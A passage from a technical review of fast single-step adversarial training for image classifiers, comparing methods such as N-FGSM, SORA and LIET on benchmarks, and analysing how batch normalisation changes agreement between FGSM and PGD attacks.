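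On ImageNet at 16/255, training with the γ penalty gave clean accuracy 13 points lower than PGD training did, and robustness was no better. Qin and colleagues suspect that 16/255 is too large for the task, since perturbations of that size visibly added parts of other objects to the images.

Teymourian and colleagues varied the weight λ of the ELLE penalty on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| λ | Clean (%) | Under PGD-10 (%) |
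|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.74 | 45.10 |
| 4,000 | 81.12 | 44.27 |
| 8,000 | 79.10 | 42.63 |
| 12,000 | 76.55 | 41.35 |
| 20,000 | 73.52 | 39.52 |

Raising the weight twentyfold lowered clean accuracy by ten points and robust accuracy by almost six. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, weights of 4,000 to 16,000 gave better robustness than 1,000, so the right weight depends on the data.

GradAlign seems to lower clean accuracy less at its usual weight of 0.2. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, it reached 82.4% clean accuracy, compared with 79.9% for their own method, although they argue that GradAlign constrains the network too much and lowers clean accuracy.

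### Stronger noise without clipping

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues published in 2022, widens the noise of random-start FGSM to twice the budget and doesn't clip the result back to the budget:

$$x' = x + \eta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim U(-2\epsilon,\, 2\epsilon).$$

N-FGSM training takes the same two forward and two backward passes as FGSM training. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, final accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% with random-start FGSM training and 45.3% with N-FGSM.

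This result is relevant to the dispute over why random starts help. *Fast is better than free* attributes the benefit to variety, while *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* attributes it to shorter perturbations.

N-FGSM's perturbations are longer than FGSM's. If the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, the mean squared change per pixel is 4ε²/3 + ε², so the perturbation is typically 1.53 times as long. Shorter perturbations therefore cannot explain why N-FGSM is stable.

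Teymourian and colleagues favour variety. They point out that multiplying the noise range by k makes the space of possible noise kᵈ times as large, and stress that the perturbations also vary more in size. The second part of this argument is weak for whole images. With 3,072 independent values, the Euclidean length of uniform noise varies by less than 1% from one draw to the next, so the noise mostly varies the perturbation's direction and the change to each pixel.

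Their tuning runs for N-FGSM on PathMNIST separate the two factors better than either argument does. The lengths in the table come from the same calculation as above.

| Noise limit | Gradient step | Typical length (FGSM = 1) | Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| 2ε | ε | 1.53 | 18.84 |
| 3ε | ε | 2.00 | 20.59 |
| 2ε | 2ε | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| 3ε | 2ε | 2.65 | 4.45 |
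| 2ε | 0.75ε | 1.38 | 27.61 |
| 2ε | 0.5ε | 1.26 | 37.08 |

Wider noise helped when the gradient step was fixed at ε, even though it made the perturbation longer. Shortening the gradient step while keeping the noise at 2ε helped much more. The perturbation's total length is a poor predictor of the result, since the shortest perturbation did worst. The distance travelled along the gradient matters more, because FGSM relies on the straight-line approximation over that distance.

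The evidence for noise is weaker than it looks in the table, because PGD-10 overestimates robustness here. The network in the second row had only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is stronger, since N-FGSM's advantage there holds under AutoAttack.

Both explanations seem partly right. Training on PGD perturbations moved to the corners of the box works, so perturbations don't need to vary inside the box when the attack is good. N-FGSM works on CIFAR-10 with long perturbations, so the total perturbation doesn't need to be short when the noise is wide enough.

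Shortening the gradient step also has a drawback, because a step short enough to prevent collapse on one dataset can be needlessly weak on another. On CIFAR-10, where N-FGSM was already stable, halving its step raised clean accuracy from 79.1% to 86.6% but cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%.

### Adapting the step to the curvature

SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' method, adjusts the step during training. Let g be the gradient at the noisy starting point, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after a step of length α along p. The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, at the start of the step and p·g′ at the end. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at

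$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - r}, \qquad r = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}.$$

When r is close to 1, the slope has hardly fallen, so the peak is far away and a longer step is safe. When r is 0.5, the slope has halved and the peak is one more step away. If r is 1 or more, the slope isn't falling and there is no peak ahead, so the attack can use the longest step allowed. Unlike PertAlign, which is a cosine, r also falls when the gradient shrinks without changing direction, which it must do to detect a peak.

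SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio and uses it to set the step for the next batch:

$$v \leftarrow 0.95\,v + 0.05\,r, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\!\left(2\epsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1 - v}\right),$$

with α* = 2ε if v is at least 1. The fixed value of 0.02 replaces the length of the trial step for stability. At a budget of 8/255, SORA uses the maximum step of 16/255 when v is above about 0.68. The step falls to about 10/255 at v = 0.5 and to 5/255 at v = 0.

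The attack starts at a random point in the box and moves each pixel value along its gradient sign by a random amount between 0 and α*. It clips the result only to the valid pixel range. Like PertAlign, SORA gets the second gradient from the weight update, so it takes no more passes than FGSM.

The table compares the methods' accuracy, in per cent, on a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255. Teymourian and colleagues ran the earlier methods mostly with their authors' recommended settings.

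| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 82.6 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 1.0 |
| GradAlign | 82.4 | 42.5 | 45.7 | 0.8 |
| ELLE | 83.7 | 40.6 | 79.8 | 34.6 |
| N-FGSM | 79.1 | 44.0 | 74.9 | 1.9 |
| SORA | 79.9 | 43.8 | 84.9 | 35.5 |
| PGD-2 | 83.8 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 40.8 |
| PGD-10 | 79.4 | 46.2 | 77.6 | 50.7 |

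On CIFAR-10, SORA stayed at its maximum step after the first few batches, so it acted much like N-FGSM and scored about the same. On PathMNIST, it kept readjusting the step. Removing the adaptive step there cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation between pixels cut it only to 45.4%. SORA's results therefore support adapting the step length more than adding this random variation.

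Teymourian and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to their claim that SORA matches or beats every other fast method in every setting. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images, reached 45.9% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture. On PathMNIST, PGD-2 used a third forward and backward pass and was about five points more robust than SORA.

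### The comparison with multi-step training in 2026

Papers on fast training often use different architectures and schedules, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than 20 methods in one codebase. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, for 100 epochs each with the same optimiser and no extra data. They kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images from each run and averaged the results over three runs. The perturbation budget for these results was 8/255, according to Pan's paper on weight drift.

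The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent and training time in minutes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 32 | 135 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 32 | 136 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 94 | 599 |
| ELLE | 32.5 | 21.2 | 18.8 | 49 | 321 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 49 | 255 |
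| FGSM-PGI | 49.9 | 26.3 | 19.6 | 44 | 187 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 43 | 191 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 117 | 476 |

FGSM-PGI starts each perturbation from gradients saved earlier in training. LIET, by Pan, Yao and colleagues, removes label information during training. Both come within 0.6 points of PGD training on all three datasets and take about 40% as long. FGSM-PGI needs 18.6 GB of graphics memory on Tiny-ImageNet, about four times as much as LIET or PGD.

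Weight averaging strongly affects this comparison. PGD training loses six points on CIFAR-10 without it. Pan and Yao state that they applied averaging to every method, so the fair comparison is with averaged PGD. Many single-step methods would seem to beat PGD without averaging by several points.

The linearity penalties do poorly for the computation they require. GradAlign is only 0.2 points ahead of N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and takes almost three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, it is less robust than N-FGSM and slower than PGD, so it no longer serves the purpose of fast training. ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

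The ranking of training methods also depends on the attack used to test them. On CIFAR-10, LIET beats PGD training with weight averaging under PGD-50, by 56.0% to 54.2%, but falls slightly behind under AutoAttack. PGD seems to overstate the robustness of networks trained with a single step, even when they haven't collapsed.

Later results change the ranking only slightly. Pan's single-step training with weight resets scores slightly higher than every method in the table on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and ties with PGD training on CIFAR-10. SORA is not in the benchmark, but it probably wouldn't lead there, since in its own paper it tied with N-FGSM on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 2.5 points behind PGD-10.

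The same method can score very differently under different protocols. NuAT reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark but 18.6% in Teymourian and colleagues' experiments with the same architecture. The two groups used different schedules and settings, and checkpoint selection can hide a collapse late in training. A half-point lead in either set of results is therefore weak evidence that one method is better in general.

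### Does the loss have to be straight?

One step is enough if the loss is perfectly straight, but a penalty with a fixed weight does not guarantee that it will be. GradAlign collapsed on PathMNIST with all four convolutional architectures that Teymourian and colleagues tried. They used the weight recommended for CIFAR, and a larger one might have worked. GradAlign and ELLE also sample random points, but the loss tends to curve more along the attack's path.

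N-FGSM, FGSM-PGI and LIET avoid collapse on the standard datasets without penalising curvature directly, so a linearity penalty is not necessary. In some settings, plain FGSM training works without any fix. It did not collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255 in the GradAlign experiments. A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM scored 21.9% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 22.2% from PGD-2 training, and PertAlign stayed close to 1 in the transformer experiments.

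It is less clear whether the loss itself must stay fairly straight. Networks can avoid collapse without a penalty and still end up with well-aligned gradients, because training on good perturbations tends to straighten the loss. But the alignment need not be perfect. Teymourian and colleagues report that PertAlign can drop to around 0.7 on ResNets, a turn of about 45°, whereas it falls to nearly zero in a collapse.

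## What does batch normalisation do to the agreement?

Many image classifiers, including most ResNets, contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal activations and make training less sensitive to its settings. After ordinary training, networks with these layers are easier to fool with PGD than networks without them. The few published FGSM results suggest the opposite for that attack, so batch normalisation seems to reduce agreement between the two attacks. When a network trains only on adversarial images, the layers seem to have little effect on how much the gradient changes direction.

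### A fixed affine map at test time

During training, the layer takes an activation h from each of the M images in a batch and computes the mean μ and variance σ² of these values. (In convolutional networks, the mean and variance also cover all positions in each image.) Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, write the output for image i as

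$$\tilde h_i = \gamma\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta.$$

The network learns the scale γ and the shift β, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. The layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, μ̂ and σ̂², which replace the batch's own values at test time. Everything except h is then constant:

$$\tilde h = a h + b, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + c}}, \qquad b = \beta - a\hat\mu.$$

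At test time, batch normalisation is an affine map that multiplies its input by a scale a and then adds a shift. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, point out that no actual normalisation happens at this stage. An engineer can multiply the previous layer's weights by a, adjust its bias to match, and delete the batch normalisation layer. The network still computes the same function, so its FGSM and PGD perturbations are the same apart from rounding.

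Batch normalisation adds no curvature of its own at test time, so a ReLU network that contains it is still piecewise linear. Any effect on input curvature must come from the learned weights and the stored scales.

A large scale a makes the input gradient longer. If an activation's stored standard deviation is 0.1 and γ is 1, the layer multiplies changes in that activation by 10. The scale and shift also determine where the next ReLU switches, which for positive γ is at h = μ̂ − β√(σ̂² + c)/γ. Training usually starts with γ = 1 and β = 0, which puts the switching point at the average activation, so a typical unit is active for about half of the inputs.

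Batch normalisation's scales and shifts can change robustness even if the other weights stay fixed. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, found that adversarially fine-tuning only the batch normalisation layers gave a CIFAR-10 network some robustness, but training only those layers from scratch, with random weights elsewhere, did not.

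### Attacks in training mode

If the attacker leaves the network in training mode, the layer uses the current batch's mean and variance, and the map is no longer affine. Ignoring c and the learned scale and shift, the normalised value ĥᵢ responds to the activation of image j as follows:

$$\frac{\partial \hat h_i}{\partial h_j} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - \frac{1}{M} - \frac{\hat h_i \hat h_j}{M}\right).$$

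The first term is 1 when i and j are the same image and 0 otherwise. The other two terms connect every image to every other image in the batch. An attack that maximises the batch's total loss therefore changes each image partly to raise the loss on the others, so the same image gets a different perturbation in a different batch.

In the extreme case of a batch of two, a unit's normalised values are always 1 and −1 if its activations for the two images differ. A small change to either image doesn't affect these values, so the gradient through the unit is zero. In larger batches, each image has only a weak effect on any other image's normalised values, but there are more images. If a perturbation raises an activation equally in every image, the batch mean rises by the same amount and the normalised values don't change.

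Training mode also complicates comparisons between FGSM and PGD. FGSM computes its gradient while all the other images are clean, but after PGD's first step every image in the batch has changed. PGD may then reverse the perturbation of a pixel in one image because the other images have changed.

The attack can also alter the stored averages, because in training mode they normally update on every forward pass. If each update replaces 10% of the average, 35% of the old value remains after ten passes. Test mode avoids these problems because the network is then a fixed function of each image.

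The network in test mode may differ from the network during training. Xie and Yuille found that during adversarial training, the batch variance on some channels did not converge to the stored variance, although the means almost matched. They tried using the stored statistics for the last ten epochs of training.

### Smoother in the weights

Batch normalisation is said to make networks smoother, but this refers to the loss as a function of the weights. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) found that it makes the training loss change more slowly and its gradients more stable, which allows larger training steps.

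A single normalised unit shows why we can infer little about smoothness in the input from smoothness in the weights. The unit computes w·x, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying w by 10 makes both the numerator and the denominator ten times as large, so the output for every image stays the same, as do the input gradient and the perturbations. But a weight update of a given length now turns w only a tenth as far. The gradient with respect to w is a tenth as long and the second derivatives are a hundredth as large, so the loss is much smoother in the weights.

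### Exploding gradients before training

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, showed that gradients grow exponentially with depth in untrained networks with batch normalisation, which suggests that batch normalisation could make the input gradient much longer. Mean field theory studies random networks in the limit of very wide layers, where sums over many units behave predictably.

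A rough calculation for ReLU units and large batches shows where the growth comes from. About half of the units are inactive, so passing back through the ReLU halves the gradient's mean square. The random weights then multiply it by a factor v, which depends on their initial variance. Normalisation divides it by the variance of the next layer's activations across the batch. Since normalisation removes the part that all the images share, that variance is only

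$$v\left(\frac12 - \frac{1}{2\pi}\right) \approx 0.34\,v.$$

The mean square therefore changes by a factor of about 0.5/0.34, or 1.47, per layer. Because v cancels, changing the initial weight variance cannot stop the growth. The gradient's length grows by 21% per layer, or 46-fold over 20 layers. Without normalisation, standard initialisation sets v to 2, which keeps the length roughly constant.

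The gradient also changes direction faster in these random networks. The layers keep their activations at a fixed overall size while magnifying small differences, so the angle between two nearby inputs grows by the same 21% per layer. An angle of 1° becomes 6.8° after ten layers. The share of units that switch rises from about 0.6% to 3.8%, which makes a single step less reliable.

The result applies to fully connected networks with random weights and no skip connections (paths that let a signal bypass some layers). It also assumes infinite width, but this is its least restrictive assumption. *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width* (2022) finds that infinite-width predictions are very accurate for fully connected networks of finite width, and that their error does not grow with depth in networks with batch normalisation. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) concerns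 batch normalisation without gradient explosion, so gradient explosion may be avoidable under other conditions.

A bigger limitation is that training changes the gradients. Yang and colleagues found that gradient size varied far less between layers after a single optimisation step. Their theory therefore can't be used to predict the size or stability of a trained ResNet's input gradient.

### FGSM and PGD rank the networks differently

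Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much the gradient changes direction between nearby inputs in trained networks. Their metric, local input gradient similarity (LIGS), is the average cosine similarity between the gradients at an input and at a nearby point, as in GradAlign. LIGS normally picks the nearby point by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, whereas GradAlign uses uniform noise.

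Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation had a significantly lower LIGS than one without it throughout ordinary training on CIFAR-10. It was lower whether they chose the nearby point using uniform noise, FGSM or PGD.

A lower LIGS means the gradient turns more, so FGSM should be less effective. The table gives the accuracy (%) of standard-trained CIFAR-10 networks. PGD took 20 steps.

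| Network | Batch normalisation | Clean | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, l2 budget of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | No | 90.06 | 32.51 | 70.47 | 51.30 |
| VGG11 | Yes | 92.48 | 40.86 | 63.87 | 39.31 |
| VGG16 | No | 91.89 | 23.26 | 63.18 | 34.01 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 93.70 | 51.28 | 56.05 | 28.61 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 92.15 | 28.23 | 49.33 | 29.24 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 95.60 | 38.07 | 36.37 | 9.15 |

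VGG16 with batch normalisation looks more than twice as robust under FGSM as VGG16 without it, but is less robust under PGD. Benz and colleagues tested nine pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, and in every pair the network with batch normalisation was less robust under PGD.

The budgets differ, so the table doesn't prove that the number of steps causes the reversal. Without PGD results at 4/255, we cannot rule out that PGD would also favour batch normalisation at that budget. But the ResNet-50 results do show that FGSM fails on some images. PGD at 1/255 reduced the normalised network's accuracy to 36.37%, while FGSM at 4/255 reduced it only to 38.07%. Every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 4/255, so the best attack at 4/255 would leave accuracy at 36.37% or lower.

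Galloway and colleagues provide evidence closer to the missing budget. They used standard training for networks with and without batch normalisation, then attacked them with iterative methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without batch normalisation and then with it.

| Network and data | Clean | Random noise | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6 / 94.5 | 83.6 / 78.1 | 27.1 / 10 |
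| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9 / 88.7 | 79 / 73 | 52.9 / 35.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 / 95.9 | 69 / 58 | 20.3 / 14.9 |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 97.95 / 97.88 | 93.0 / 76.6 | 66.7 / 22.9 |

(The WideResNet in the "without" column still has one batch normalisation layer, before the classification layer.)

On SVHN, the attack's budget was 0.03 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 3.8/255. The network without batch normalisation thus did better against PGD at almost the same budget as in Benz and colleagues' FGSM test, though on a different dataset and architecture. On CIFAR-10, the scale ran from −2 to 2, so the budget was only about 1.9/255.

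The MNIST network had only one batch normalisation layer, yet its accuracy under attack fell by 44 points. Exponential growth over many layers cannot explain a drop this large.

An FGSM test alone can thus give the wrong ranking. *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) treats batch normalisation as a defence because it raised accuracy under FGSM from 23% to 69% at a budget of 0.1. The review did not test this defence against PGD.

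Gradient masking could explain the normalised networks' high FGSM accuracy but not their low PGD accuracy, because masking would raise their measured accuracy under PGD too. Galloway and colleagues tried to rule out masking on ImageNet by transferring perturbations between VGG networks. Perturbations from an unnormalised VGG-11 left a normalised VGG-11 with 42.4% accuracy, while the reverse transfer left the unnormalised network with 58.8%. They took this as confirmation that normalised networks are more vulnerable.

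That comparison changes both the source and the target. In their other results, only the target changes. With perturbations from the unnormalised VGG-11, the normalised versions of VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 were 5 to 6 points more accurate than the unnormalised ones. With perturbations from the normalised VGG-11, the normalised versions were 6 to 13 points less accurate. Perturbations seem to transfer best between networks of the same kind, so the test gives little evidence about which kind is more vulnerable.

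### Comparing the explanations

The effect of batch normalisation has at least four possible explanations. The table shows how each would affect accuracy if nothing else changed.

| Explanation | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient turns more | Higher | Unclear |
| The gradient is longer | Lower | Lower |
| The loss is saturated at the clean image | Higher | Little change |
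| The stored statistics don't fit adversarial images | Lower | Lower |
| Observed with batch normalisation | Higher | Lower |

None of the four alone explains both observations. A larger gradient that also changes direction more would explain them. PGD could use the greater sensitivity by following the gradient as it changes direction, while a large single step would often go in the wrong direction.

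The LIGS measurements directly support the claim that gradients turn more with batch normalisation. Benz and colleagues also compared batch normalisation with Fixup, an initialisation method that lets deep ResNets train without it. The networks with batch normalisation had a lower LIGS at almost the same clean accuracy, so the difference isn't simply a result of higher accuracy.

They suggest that batch normalisation helps networks learn non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on images whose only useful features were non-robust. Without batch normalisation, it never did better than chance. With batch normalisation, it began to learn after about 25 epochs, and LIGS then dropped quickly. On images with mainly robust features, LIGS stayed above 0.9. In a third dataset, the robust and non-robust features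 pointed to different classes. The network with batch normalisation first followed the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with their labels, and later switched to the non-robust ones. The network without it kept following the robust features.

These experiments explain how batch normalisation can affect curvature even though it is affine at test time. It changes which features the network learns, and those features remain in the weights.

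The evidence that batch normalisation lengthens gradients is less direct. In Galloway and colleagues' small-image experiments, batch normalisation also lowered accuracy under random noise, which suggests that it makes networks more sensitive in general. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the loss of accuracy. On MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, it raised the normalised network's accuracy under attack from 8.6% to 66.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 98.2% to 96.2%. Smaller weights usually shorten the gradient, but weight decay can also change which features the network learns. Measuring gradient length on the same trained networks would be a better test.

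When a network is extremely confident, its loss saturates and rounding can spoil the gradient. In single precision, the true class's probability rounds to 1 once the wrong classes' combined probability falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The computed gradient then loses the term that lowers the true class's score, so the signs FGSM uses may be wrong. PGD may recover after its first steps.

Benz and colleagues also ran PGD on a loss based on the gap between class scores, which doesn't saturate in this way. At 1/255, VGG16 scored 63.46% without batch normalisation and 54.58% with it, close to the results for cross-entropy. Saturation therefore doesn't explain the PGD ranking. Repeating FGSM with the same loss would show whether saturation explains the FGSM ranking.

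Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, suggest that adversarial images shift the activations away from the mean and variance that batch normalisation stored from clean images. When they replaced these statistics with those of the perturbed test batch, without retraining, accuracy rose sharply.

| Network and data | Statistics | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
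|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Stored | 92.1 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Batch | 87.2 | 67.3 | 46.6 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Stored | 93.6 | 65.6 | 53.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Batch | 91.4 | 81.1 | 57.6 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Stored | 62.7 | 12.5 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Batch | 63.5 | 29.2 | 19.0 |

The two attacks did not consistently agree more closely when the network used batch statistics. The gap between their accuracies shrank from 25 to 21 points on ResNet-20, but grew from 12 to 24 on VGG16 and from 8 to 10 on ImageNet.

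The higher accuracies also don't prove that inaccurate statistics cause the vulnerability. For a fair test, the attacker has to compute the perturbations with batch statistics, because perturbations computed with the stored statistics target a different function. Part of the gain may come from perturbing the whole batch, since subtracting the batch mean removes any shift that the images share. A single adversarial image among many clean ones would barely change the mean, so most of its shift would remain.

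Two further points count against this explanation. Folding the stored statistics into the weights leaves a network that is just as vulnerable but has no stored statistics that could be inaccurate. Layer normalisation and group normalisation also reduce robustness, even though they compute new statistics for each image. In Benz and colleagues' l2 test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, accuracy under PGD was 29.2% without normalisation, 9.2% with batch normalisation, 7.2% with layer normalisation and 6.4% with group normalisation.

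Recent studies do not settle the question. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) estimates the layer's statistics with shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards a common value, and reports better robustness under both FGSM and PGD. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares matched networks with and without batch normalisation under random and structured noise on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks with batch normalisation often stay accurate at low noise levels and then fail more abruptly.

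No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison of normalised and unnormalised networks under FGSM and PGD at the same budget. Direct measurements of the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations with and without batch normalisation also seem to be missing. Zhao and Bagchi measured such cosines on transformers, but varied the budget rather than the normalisation.

### Adversarial training with and without the layer

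The effect of batch normalisation in adversarial training depends on whether the training data includes clean images. Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained only on adversarial images kept a LIGS close to 1 throughout, and that batch normalisation changed neither LIGS nor robust accuracy.

Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, found that batch normalisation helped in the same setting. It lowered the gradient norm and the leading Hessian eigenvalue of the training loss, and accuracy rose. On MNIST with a training budget of 0.4, their network failed to train without it.

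Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, but they trained on clean and adversarial images together. The table shows results from both studies, in per cent, first without batch normalisation and then with it.

| Training images | Network, data and test budget | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.1 / 75.5 | 39.2 / 43.2 | 34.5 / 39.4 |
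| Adversarial only | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 55.8 / 66.4 | 29.8 / 34.0 | 21.3 / 24.3 |
| Clean and adversarial | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 81.1 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 23.7 | 16.5 / 12.5 |
| Clean and adversarial | ResNet-50, ImageNet, 8/255 | 74.1 / 59.3 | 22.5 / 13.6 | 9.4 / 6.2 |

(The last row is from Wang and colleagues, whose abstract gives 23.56% instead of 22.45% for PGD.)

The usual explanation, from Xie and Yuille, is that clean and adversarial images produce activations with different means and variances. If they arrive in separate batches, each kind is normalised with its own statistics during training, but both are normalised with the same stored average at test time. To reduce this mismatch, Kurakin and colleagues put both kinds in every batch when they scaled adversarial training to ImageNet with batch normalisation. Both kinds must still share one mean and variance,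 however. Separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images avoid this during training, but at test time nobody knows which layer to use for a given image.

Wang and colleagues removed the layers but also used a redesigned ResNet that standardises its weights, so some of the gain may come from the redesign. They also report greater smoothness without batch normalisation, measured by how much the class probabilities change under PGD. On a ResNet-26, the average change was 4.93 with batch normalisation and 3.00 without it. A small gradient or a large margin can lower this measure even if the gradient changes direction just as much, so the lower figure doesn't show that FGSM and PGD agree more closely.

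### Stored statistics and averaged weights

Batch normalisation can also distort measurements of catastrophic overfitting. Pan found that the averaged weights stay robust during a collapse, but only with recalibrated batch statistics. With outdated statistics, the averaged network scored no better than chance, so Pan recomputed the means and variances on 4,096 training images before every measurement.

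Averaging checkpoints' weights does not average their activation variances. Suppose a unit depends only on pixel A in one checkpoint and only on pixel B in another, with a weight of 1 in both cases. If the pixels are independent and each has a variance of 1, the unit's output has a variance of 1 in each checkpoint. After averaging, the unit has a weight of 0.5 on each pixel, so its output has a variance of 0.5. A layer that still divides by the old standard deviation of 1 then returns a signal 71% as large as it should be. Ten such layers would shrink the signal to about 3%. Real checkpoints are usually more alike than this, but errors can still build up over many layers.

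The collapse also appears in the ordinary validation results, where accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, so recalibration did not cause it.

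## What does a match or a mismatch reveal about a model?

If FGSM and PGD produce the same perturbation, the signs of the input gradient were probably stable along the path that PGD took. This is evidence about one path at one perturbation budget, so showing that the network is smooth or robust requires further measurements.

"Smooth" can mean that the loss changes little when the input moves a little, which requires a short gradient. It can also mean that the gradient changes slowly. Agreement between the attacks is evidence about the gradient's direction, not its length.

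### A steep classifier with perfect agreement

The earlier linear score has 3,072 weights, each 0.01 or −0.01. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM and PGD both lower it by 0.96, enough to misclassify an image that was correctly classified with a score of 0.5. If we divide every weight by ten and adjust the bias so that the image still scores 0.5, the same perturbation lowers the score by only 0.096, and the image is still classified correctly. The attacks agree perfectly in direction, loss and outcome on both classifiers, but only the second classifier is robust on this image.

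Dividing the score by the sum of its absolute gradient entries distinguishes these classifiers. The result is the budget at which a linear approximation predicts an error, about 4/255 and 42/255 in this case. The gradient's length alone can be misleading, because rescaling the score changes that length without changing any classification.

Standard and robust deep networks also differ in steepness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured the sum of the absolute entries in the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images.

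| Network | Training | Average gradient sum | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 3,013 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 57 | 34.96 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 3,892 | 0.00 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 37 | 56.16 |
| Swin-L | Standard | 2,408 | 0.00 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 34 | 59.56 |

They then trained a Swin-B on clean images only, with a penalty on this sum. It reached 51.58% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for training with three-step PGD. The gap was only 0.4 points at 1/255 and 1.2 points at 2/255, as we would expect if the gradient at the clean image describes a small box better than a large one. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 reached 30.00% using the smooth activation GELU but only 6.82% using ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference to the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, which make the penalty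 hard to minimise.

A small gradient does not prove robustness either. PGD-10 failed on 0.25% of the images for the standard ResNet-50, and the average gradient sum on those images was 0.03, about a hundred-thousandth of the overall average. AutoAttack still fooled the network on every image. The loss was probably saturated on the images where PGD-10 failed.

### Robust networks that are not smooth

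Robustness also does not imply smoothness. Gowal and colleagues computed the gradients of the class scores at 100 random points around test images. In a nearly linear network, these gradients would lie along a few shared directions. The gradients of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network did not, so the network is not smooth near its data. It still kept 88.21% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 under PGD with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts.

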